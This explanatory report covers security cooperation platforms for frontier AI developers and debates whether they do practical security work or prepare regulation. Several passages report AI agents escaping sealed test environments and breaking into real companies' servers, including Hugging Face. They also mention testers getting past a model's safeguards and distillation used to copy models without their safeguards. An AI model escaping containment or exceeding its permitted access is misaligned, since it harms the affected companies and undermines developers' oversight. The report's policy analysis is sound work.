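# Public-private security cooperation platforms for frontier AI developers

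## What a security cooperation platform for AI developers is

A security cooperation platform is a standing arrangement through which AI developers, public bodies and often other firms exchange security information or coordinate action on it. This report covers platforms for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These developers have joined several such platforms since 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, signed an agreement to share information on threats. The US government opened Gold Eagle, a central point for handling software flaws, and Japan's financial regulator convened a working group of banks and AI firms. People disagree about whether these bodies do practical security work or mainly prepare regulation, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as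 practical work.

A platform can bring together five kinds of participant. Developers know what their models can do and see what customers try to do with them. Security agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), track hostile states and criminal groups. Regulators supervise particular industries and can make advice mandatory. Operators of critical infrastructure (banks, power companies, hospitals) run the systems that attackers would most like to reach. Open-source maintainers look after software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Many are volunteers who may lack the money and time to secure it, as Gold wrote in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, but fixes usually have to go through them. A platform need not have all five. The membership list in the Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination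 Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) includes large commercial banks, the Bank of Japan, and technology firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but no open-source project.

Information sharing differs from incident reporting, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them by what triggers them and which way the information flows. Information sharing is continuous, mostly voluntary, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. A security cooperation platform mostly handles information sharing and sometimes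 helps with incident response. The Forum argues for separate sharing and reporting channels because companies will share less if they fear being penalized for it. One remedy is a safe harbor, a legal promise that information a company shares in a set way will not be used against it.

### Four kinds of information

Participants share information about threats that vary in who is in danger and who can respond. Some of these threats are to the developer itself. A thief might copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and then run it without the developer's safeguards. Adversarial distillation is a slower way to get a similar result. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it involves an outsider collecting a strong model's answers on an industrial scale, against the provider's terms, and training another model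 on them. Meserole (2026) explained in *The AI Security Landscape* that the new model gains the original's capabilities without its safeguards. A developer that spots the accounts doing this can describe their pattern to its competitors, who may well be the next targets.

Misuse is a separate matter because the attacker is the developer's customer and the victim is someone else. Meserole's testimony includes a case from autumn 2025, the first known malware that called general-purpose AI models while it ran and had them write malicious functions on demand. The model's developer can block the account, but potential victims need threat intelligence, meaning information on who is attacking, how they do it and what signs to look for.

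Developers also learn of flaws in other people's systems, because their models find them. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Anthropic had no power to repair wolfSSL for everyone who runs it.

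The last kind is news of incidents that a developer's own models cause. More than once in 2026, an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) got out of a sealed test environment and broke into a real company's servers. In such a case, the developer has the logs and the company has the damaged systems, while other developers may be running similar tests that week.

No single channel handles all of this. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers flaws in AI models, threats of unauthorized access to the models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Under the third category, a member could warn the others that its new model is good at breaking into software. The wolfSSL flaw itself would fall outside the agreement, and the people who needed to hear about it were not members.

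### Four forms of platform

The arrangements that have grown up around AI developers take four main forms:

- A member-run sharing body belongs to the companies in it. The older model is the ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, through which the firms of one industry exchange cyber threat information. The Forum's agreement is the frontier AI counterpart. It began with six companies, and it limits what a recipient may do with what it learns.
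- A clearinghouse receives reports of software flaws, removes duplicates, checks them and passes them to those who can fix them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), adds a further job for the US one: to coordinate who scans which software, so that several teams do not hunt for the same bug.
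- A working group brings practitioners together to agree on what the threat is and what to do about it, as in Japan. What comes out is typically a document.
- A bilateral testing agreement joins one developer and one public body. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, under which CAISI tests models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such agreements since August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them.

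Some programs are hard to classify. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders, is privately run, and Anthropic picks the members and supplies the tool. But for open-source software it works much like a clearinghouse, since Anthropic and the security firms it hires reproduce each suspected flaw, look for an existing fix and then write to the maintainers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be better suited to run such work in the medium term.

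### Why the forums multiplied in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch text, says the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. Anthropic's security researchers wrote at the time that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. Meserole disputes that this was a sudden jump, pointing out that in 2025 researchers at UC Berkeley found 15 unknown flaws with the models of the day and Google's Big Sleep agent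 found roughly 20. He is probably right about the trend, and some of the difference must come from how much computing each team used. But the volume still changed the work of defenders, because until then bugs had been found slowly enough for people to keep up with fixing them.

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos before attackers could get a similar model. It started in April with eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). Early access sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. By 22 May, partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but only 75 of the 530 serious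 bugs that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had patches, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Organizations outside the program had neither the model nor the findings. Japanese banks told their minister in April that there were limits to what each could work out alone, according to a transcript from the Financial Services Agency (2026). The working group followed in May as a response to Mythos, as Okasaka reported in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. The US order for a clearinghouse came three weeks later. Mythos explains why banks and utilities wanted to take part in such platforms, but it does not explain the Forum's agreement or the first CAISI agreements, which are older than the model.

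### Self-regulation, co-regulation and command regulation

Whether these forums compete with regulation or contribute to it depends on what one means by regulation, which is best seen as a scale based on who writes the rules and who punishes breaches. For example, under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a software flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic sets its own delay, which has been 90 days. For serious flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days because other people's models are now more likely to find the same bug independently, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). This is self-regulation because the company writes and enforces its own rule and faces no legal penalty for breaking it.

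In co-regulation, the law sets the duty and the penalty, while industry or private bodies write or check much of the detail. A statute might fine developers that delay acting on serious flaws but let an industry body set the deadline. Under command regulation, at the far end of the range, the state would write the 30-day deadline into the rule, send its own inspectors and impose the fine.

A platform is a channel for information and can operate alongside any of these. The June executive order, for example, includes both voluntary collaboration and command regulation. It makes the clearinghouse a voluntary collaboration with industry, and its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. It also has CISA issue binding directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, which is command regulation, though of the government's own agencies.

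### A test for operational output

A platform's output is operational if a named recipient acted on it before harm occurred. It counts as rule preparation if it is a definition, template, standard or draft. Some output, such as a warning that nobody uses, is neither.

The OpenBSD flaw is a fairly clear case. It let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it to a named recipient who could act, the system's maintainers, and they patched it before Anthropic described it publicly. The case less clearly meets the requirement that this happen before any harm, because nobody can show that no attacker had used the flaw in 27 years, and machines stay exposed until their owners install the patch. Still, the fix existed before the public description could help attackers find the flaw.

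Most flaw reports have not led to a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by November, of which only 217, well under 1%, were marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck is a security vendor, and the ledger omits much of what Glasswing's partners fix in their own code. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports Anthropic's own October figures, which include data from just 33 organizations and show over 9,300 patches against more than 135,000 flaws, or about one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws. The two counts measure different things, but in both, the number of flaws found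 is a poor guide to how many are fixed.

The Japanese working group produced an example of a meeting report. The group met on 14 May 2026, and on 22 May the Financial Services Agency, the regulator, sent financial firms *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026), which the group had compiled. Under the document, top executives should take charge, and firms should rank their systems, close unnecessary network ports, check that maintenance contracts cover patching at night and on holidays, and set criteria for deliberately suspending a service. The suspension criteria had been a draft measure at a meeting on 20 May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*. The advice is practical, and the guideline for carrying it out is about a month. But the document counts as rule preparation, because it sets a common standard of conduct for a whole industry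 and identifies no particular flaw or attacker. A bank that closed a port because of it would have taken operational action, but there is no public record of a bank doing so, and the regulator does not disclose the details of the group's meetings.

One forum can do both, so the test applies to single outputs, not whole forums. Japan's minister told reporters in May that the working group was "in a sense" a Japanese version of Glasswing, and that knowledge from access to frontier models could feed into it (Financial Services Agency, 2026). Within days, the Japanese government and some financial institutions had access to Mythos Preview under an understanding with the US Treasury that the minister described (Financial Services Agency, 2026). If a bank uses the model to find and close a hole in its own network, then warns the others through the group, the forum that wrote the May document will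 have produced operational work too. Glasswing also does both, since besides the patches, Anthropic undertook to work with security organizations on recommendations that might cover disclosure procedures and standards for regulated industries.

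## Two views of what the forums are for

The same forum can both pass on warnings and draft standards, so people who argue about these bodies mostly disagree about which is their main purpose. The operational view is that the forums do security work no participant could do alone. The regulatory view is that their main effect is on rules, which they prepare, shape or postpone, and people who hold this view disagree about whether that is good. OpenAI has argued for both views within about two months, though the two conflict less than they appear to.

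### The case for the operational view

The operational view starts from how little each participant can see. A developer's logs cover only its own customers. If a developer blocks an account for writing malware, its owner can sign up with a competitor the same day, and the competitor won't know about the block. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at several stages of their attacks, including scouting a target, breaking in and copying data. A state-funded group can easily pay for accounts at more than one company.

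Governments know what foreign hackers want to spy on or sabotage and which industries criminal gangs have recently begun to target, as the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted in August 2026. A developer could not work this out from its own logs. Only banks and utilities know which of their machines they cannot switch off to install a patch.

The argument also depends on speed. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and the security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. A forum whose members already know whom to call can act the same day, whereas legislation takes years to pass and then has to be implemented. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership* (Constantin, 2026) reported that three EU member states were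 two years late with the directive meant to coordinate governments and industry.

A separate argument concerns competition. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that commercial pressure could push developers into a race to the bottom on safety. Felstead also argues that voluntary joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources could reduce catastrophic risks, provided fear of antitrust law does not deter companies. If Felstead is right, a forum is worth having even when no one is under attack.

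Meserole's testimony gives the clearest account of how to organize the work. Two days after President Trump ordered a new federal clearinghouse, Meserole advised Congress to improve existing channels, arguing that trusted relationships would produce results faster than new institutions. These channels were CAISI's agreements with developers, the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement and the ISACs. He wanted them to carry a small number of messages that recipients could act on, and he worried that important warnings would get lost in a growing volume of technical detail. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may lawfully tell each other and on when the government might have to publish what companies tell it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) takes the same side of the argument but proposes a new institution, a fusion center for AI threats.

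Meserole's advice to build on existing channels suits the Forum, which runs one of them, though the Forum has a policy against lobbying and he declined to advocate specific measures. He also gave no example of a member stopping an attack because another member had warned it, perhaps only because of the agreement's confidentiality. His case therefore rests on the reasons for expecting sharing to work.

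### The open letter of August 2026

The broadest public statement of the operational view is OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of 27 August 2026. More than 100 other companies backed it on the first day, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), and the number later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, major banks and Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July.

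The signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become much more common and sophisticated within months, as models around the world improve. They think defenders have a temporary advantage, which they call a "limited window". Most of the weaknesses they list are old, such as unpatched software, weak authentication and excessive permissions. AI has made it easier for defenders to find and fix these weaknesses, but it is also making it easier for attackers to find and exploit them.

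They go on to say who should do what:

- Every organization should treat cyber defense with the urgency of a live incident and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first.
- Security companies should help the operators of critical infrastructure to install AI-powered defenses and check that fixes work, and should share threat intelligence.
- Governments should fund defense for services that lack staff or money, strengthen the existing channels between government and industry, and coordinate the response to incidents.
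- Frontier AI developers should give defenders access to models, funding and training, and should share credible threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers.

The economic reasoning behind this is simple and, I think most readers would agree, sound.

Once one organization has checked that a fix works, others can use it at little extra cost, but none of them would have paid to do the whole job for the rest. Peterson gave a version of this argument in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* when he explained why his company, the security firm Sophos, signed. He wrote that defense is a shared responsibility.

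The letter is neither operational work nor rule preparation, because it identifies no flaw or attacker and commits its signatories to no deadline. Some signatories also sell the tools they want governments to fund. But the letter proposes a good way to measure progress, which is to track how many organizations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. If the forums published those figures, that would settle much of the argument about them.

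The US government makes the same kind of case for Gold Eagle. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promised patching coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. He said this on launch day, so he was describing what Gold Eagle was designed to do.

### The case that preparing rules is the point

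People who approve of the forums as preparation for rules see their main value as a voluntary trial that leads to better law, because officials need to know what AI developers are able to do before requiring anything of them. For example, if developers spend a year sending each other incident reports in an agreed format, they will learn which questions a company can answer within a day and which take weeks of investigation. A legislature can then set its deadlines accordingly.

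This is roughly OpenAI's position. Its October paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, recommends agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models improve. The paper's main evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, from which OpenAI concludes that governments should require developers, the companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. In August, OpenAI had asked the same groups to do much of this voluntarily. The two documents are consistent if voluntary action is the stage before legislation.

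Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly treats what the company does voluntarily as a model for what the law might require of every developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a September essay in which he wrote that developers should work with government to "formalize" permanent embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and watch for safety problems. On 30 November he announced five principles for legislation. The announcement, reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), also mentions steps that Anthropic had taken on its own and that he hoped others would find useful, such as delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Both outlets are hostile to him, but the quotations are clear.

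Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7, a group of large democratic economies, accept an offer from AI executives, provided that government and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. The executives had proposed at a G7 meeting that governments share some oversight with the companies through a common framework for setting standards. The conditions matter because officials who rely only on the participating companies for information will get the information that suits those companies.

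The Frontier Model Forum, which has the best-known sharing agreement, does some of this preparatory work openly. Meserole told Congress that the Forum publishes guidance on good practice and contributes to standards so that norms keep up with the technology.

### The case against letting incumbents write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, is the best-known critic of this arrangement. In Cohere's 13 September essay, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI is dangerous and needs guardrails, but objects to who writes them. He calls the largest American developers a "cartel" that uses public fear to obtain an exemption from competition rules and then dictate terms to everyone else.

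Gomez relies on two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, needed reliable bond ratings, so it gave official status to three rating firms. It never published how other firms could qualify. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings. By Gomez's account, there were still only three firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top grades to the subprime mortgage securities that nearly brought down the world economy. The second precedent is the European car industry, where manufacturers lobbied for an antitrust waiver in the 1980s. They argued that they should control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

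His immediate target was a plan for a standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July that the body test the most powerful models before release and be funded mostly by industry, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. It would be modeled on the private body that oversees US brokers. Two days after Gomez's essay, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The comparison with rating firms fits this plan fairly well, because the companies being tested would again pay for the tests.

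The accusation fits a sharing agreement less well, because a warning about a stolen model gives nobody official status and cannot keep Cohere's products off the market. But the same companies that share warnings also discuss good practice. Cohere was not among the six Forum members that Meserole listed in June, so it has no part in those discussions, and it may later have to follow standards that grew out of them. Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has no such interest, and he said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

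Gomez thinks solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). Brookings takes a similar view, but the two differ over whether the companies' own proposal is a reasonable place to start.

The other criticism is that voluntary bodies delay regulation. A government that can point to a working forum has less reason to pass a law, and in the meantime companies go on deciding for themselves. CNA reported that Senator Bernie Sanders asked for binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise argues that self-regulation is not enough to ensure that developers decide in the public interest. According to Constantin's report on the August letter,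 the signatories were urging companies to fix weaknesses in their own software only two weeks before the EU's Cyber Resilience Act made much of that compulsory.

Either side can cite the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and said they would "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Four months after signing is slow for a committee review, but a statute would probably not have been faster.

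It is hard to prove that the forums delay legislation because nobody can observe what law would have passed without them. In the United States, there are also other explanations for the lack of a law. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reported that President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he thought China would benefit, an objection that does not depend on the forums. Infocom also reported that OpenAI supports a bill that would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. A company risks little by backing a bill that is unlikely to pass, but one would not expect this support from a company whose only aim was to avoid legislation.

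Some security practitioners worry about the opposite, that rules will crowd out the practical work. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf wants Gold Eagle to support and fund defenders, and fears it could become "just another federal compliance initiative", according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*.

### The objection that private coordination is enough

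Alex Stamos thinks the government did not need to build a new forum. He told Cybersecurity Dive that "the private sector is doing a great job." Stamos was chief security officer at Facebook and now works at Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code. Gold Eagle overlaps with three private efforts that were under way by the time it opened. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, an essay by the disclosure expert Katie Moussouris, describes them: the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organizes findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes.

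His position is narrower than the quotation suggests. He also told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of software flaws, and that the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with infrastructure operators. So he objects to a new clearinghouse under the Treasury but would keep a public agency in the system. Meserole similarly advises strengthening existing channels.

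The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, makes the more thorough version of the objection in *Defending Cyberspace* (2026). It argues that companies and software maintainers already have strong reasons to protect their own networks, so the best policy is to give them good tools and let them work in parallel. The group cites a federal program for the automated exchange of threat data, where participation had fallen by 65 percent since 2020 and recipients often ignored the data because it lacked the context they needed to act on it. It fears that a clearinghouse would repeat this failure and extend state control over AI models. As a counterexample, it offers Project Glasswing, where it says defenders found thousands of flaws and patched systems before attackers could use them.

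The Glasswing example is weaker than the group suggests, because by Moussouris's count most of the bugs Anthropic had reported were still unpatched when Gold Eagle opened. The argument from self-interest is also incomplete. A water utility may badly want to protect itself but have nobody to do the work, and a software company deciding which bug to fix first has little reason to consider the damage to other people's customers.

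The government can help fill that gap by combining what it knows about attackers with what it knows about essential services to identify which flaws matter most to the country. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government". His view carries some weight because Chainguard runs one of the private alternatives. CISA says that Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

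Moussouris identifies a limit to this reply. By her count, two and possibly three of the four criteria in CISA's directive on prioritizing security updates depend on the particular organization, so no single sequence of patches can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A government can say that a hostile state is exploiting a certain flaw in pumping equipment, which a company usually cannot, but each utility must still decide whether to fix that flaw before the one in its billing system.

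### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a few companies should have, but much of it is about facts.

The operational view needs evidence of what the forums have delivered, such as cases in which somebody received a warning or a fix and used it. Moussouris advises new programs to measure how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often bugs return, before and after they start, because otherwise nobody will know whether they helped. Confidentiality makes such evidence harder to find, since a warning that worked may leave no public trace, and a forum can claim successes that outsiders cannot check.

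Another question is whether the forums' products become rules, and whose drafts are adopted. In November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If those standards closely follow what the largest developers already do, the result will fit the view that the forums are a trial stage for law, but it will also look much like what Gomez predicted. Telling the two apart would depend on whether the standards include anything the large developers had resisted and whether smaller companies could afford to comply.

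The views also make different assumptions about candor. Sharing works only if companies tell the government things that could hurt them. CNA reported that in 2026 OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found out. Companies also have reasons to be wary. In June, after Amazon's testers got past one of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that officials had either overreacted to something they did not fully understand or been looking for an excuse to punish the company. A developer that believed either explanation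 would be less willing to report its next weakness.

The last question is whether legal duties improve cooperation. A duty would reach companies that never volunteer, but it might also lead willing ones to have a lawyer check every message. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that it was unclear what obligations might come with even voluntary participation in the clearinghouse. A 2015 US law instead offers companies legal protection for some of the monitoring they do to defend themselves. Industry regards it as essential, while the Internet Governance Project thinks it did little to increase sharing. The law was due to expire in December 2026. The EU has chosen duties, and since 11 September its Cyber Resilience Act has required reports of vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

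## The co-regulatory alternative and how it works

Scholars of business regulation have long debated whether a legal duty makes companies cooperate more or less. One view is that cooperation lasts only with a legal duty behind it. Companies may share warnings and spend money on security after a scare, but once the scare has passed, the costs remain and a company that cuts corners gains an advantage. The best-known account of how law can prevent this is *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which draws on studies of coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies.

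### Why a threat can make cooperation last

A company that expects to bargain with its regulator has a reason to delay complying, because doing so postpones the cost and may win concessions. Suppose a security upgrade would cost a developer $10 million, the regulator has a 10 percent chance of noticing that it is missing, and the fine is $50 million. The expected fine is $5 million, so the developer saves money by doing nothing. If ignoring a first warning led to closer inspection and raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, the expected fine would be $25 million and the upgrade would be cheaper.

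Ayres and Braithwaite call this escalation an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion. If a company resists, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's license and finally revokes it. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Most cases should end with persuasion, because companies know the penalties they face if they resist.

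The middle levels matter as much as the top. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public would not accept that penalty for an ordinary offense. The station knows this, so a very harsh law can produce little regulation. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June show the opposite risk, that a government will use a drastic measure.

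The theory also helps explain when people share information, which is what a security cooperation platform needs most. Braithwaite watched coal mine safety directors take a government inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. They would not have confided in an inspector who arrived looking for someone to punish, and they would have had little reason to confide in one who could not make head office pay for the repair. A developer's head of security could be in much the same position.

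The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. The theory predicts this pattern, but Ayres and Braithwaite say the data cannot show whether those agencies achieved their goals better than others. Braithwaite has since listed newer supporting studies, though his list is not a neutral survey because the theory is his own. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) discusses the pyramid alongside rival approaches, including one that starts from a company's reasons for not complying. Those reasons matter for AI developers, because the threat of a fine does little to deter a company that does not know its agent has left the test environment.

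### Companies that write their own law

Escalation can also apply to a whole industry. The state can begin by letting companies regulate themselves and threaten detailed government rules if that fails. Between the two, Ayres and Braithwaite place "enforced self-regulation", which Braithwaite had first proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, an article of 1982. It works as follows:

1. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
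2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after public interest groups have had a chance to comment.
3. An independent compliance group inside the company enforces them, and government inspectors mainly check that group.
4. If management overrules the group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
5. The state can punish the company for breaking its own rules.

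Ayres and Braithwaite use the word "coregulation" only for rules that an industry association negotiates under government oversight. Both arrangements are co-regulation in the broader sense.

The main argument for this division of labor is that insiders see more. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company came twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also slip a weak sample into the production line to see whether the laboratory reported it. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this. The same would apply to a developer's own security staff, who can attack the company's systems to see whether anyone notices.

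However, insiders will write less frankly if a regulator reads everything they write. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality units in 1978, the industry raised this objection, and the agency agreed not to ask routinely for the units' findings. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep such reports confidential only as long as management acts on them. Under this conditional safe harbor, a developer could keep a near miss private while fixing the cause, but would have to tell the regulator if it decided not to fix it.

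Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a case that supports having forums. Two competitors of Richardson-Merrell tested its drug MER/29 and found it dangerous. They warned the company, which ignored them, and there was no industry body they could send the results to. Ayres and Braithwaite think such a body, working alongside the FDA, might have averted the disaster that followed. So they see industry bodies as a useful supplement to a regulator, but not a substitute where the possible harm is severe.

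### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to apply this approach to frontier AI developers. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market or matters such as public health and security. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. These duties have applied since August 2025.

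The Act leaves the details of how to do this to a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted in consultation with industry and others. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each developer writes a framework that sets out levels of risk, the safeguards it will add at each level, and an estimate of when its models will reach the next level. The developer gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must normally also submit a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

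This is close to enforced self-regulation, with two differences. First, the developer has to notify the AI Office of its framework but does not have to wait for approval. Second, under the chapter, developers should have a senior risk officer who is not also in charge of research or products, but the commitment on responsibilities does not require that officer to tell the AI Office when management overrules them. Under the chapter, developers should also not retaliate against staff who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities, but each person decides whether to report.

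#### What signing changes

Every developer has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it proves that it meets them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that for signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. A developer that has not signed must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

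Ayres and Braithwaite would call the Code a default rule. A company may use its own system instead but has to justify doing so. Most companies are therefore spared from inventing a system, while a company that has found a better method can use it. The incentive to sign is modest, though, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. *Article 55* gives the stronger benefit, a legal presumption of conformity, only to companies that meet formal European standards, and the Code is a stopgap until those standards exist.

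Most of the best-known developers have nevertheless signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Cohere's chief executive has campaigned against rules written by the big American developers, but the company signed, perhaps because independent experts wrote the code.

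#### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Signatories must send a first report within a period that depends on the harm their model contributed to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

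The report must give the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and what the developer has done in response. The developer must then update it at least every four weeks and submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement or has reason to suspect it. If an agent breaks into a company on 1 March and the developer finds out on 20 March, the report is due by 25 March. A developer that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time, although it may be breaching other duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting a serious incident. A developer whose agent escapes from a test but does no visible damage may reasonably be unsure whether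 to report the escape.

These reports go to public authorities, and five days is too slow to warn the next victim of a fast-moving attack. They are mainly useful for holding developers to account and improving the rules. But the Code also creates a need for faster channels. Samwald and colleagues list a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" among the reasons for a developer to reassess its own risks. If one developer's agent gets out of a test environment, its competitors may have to re-examine their own tests, which they can only do if someone tells them about the incident. A sharing agreement among developers would be the obvious way to pass on such news, and the Code's preamble recognizes that cooperation may involve such agreements.

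#### The Commission's powers and its first requests

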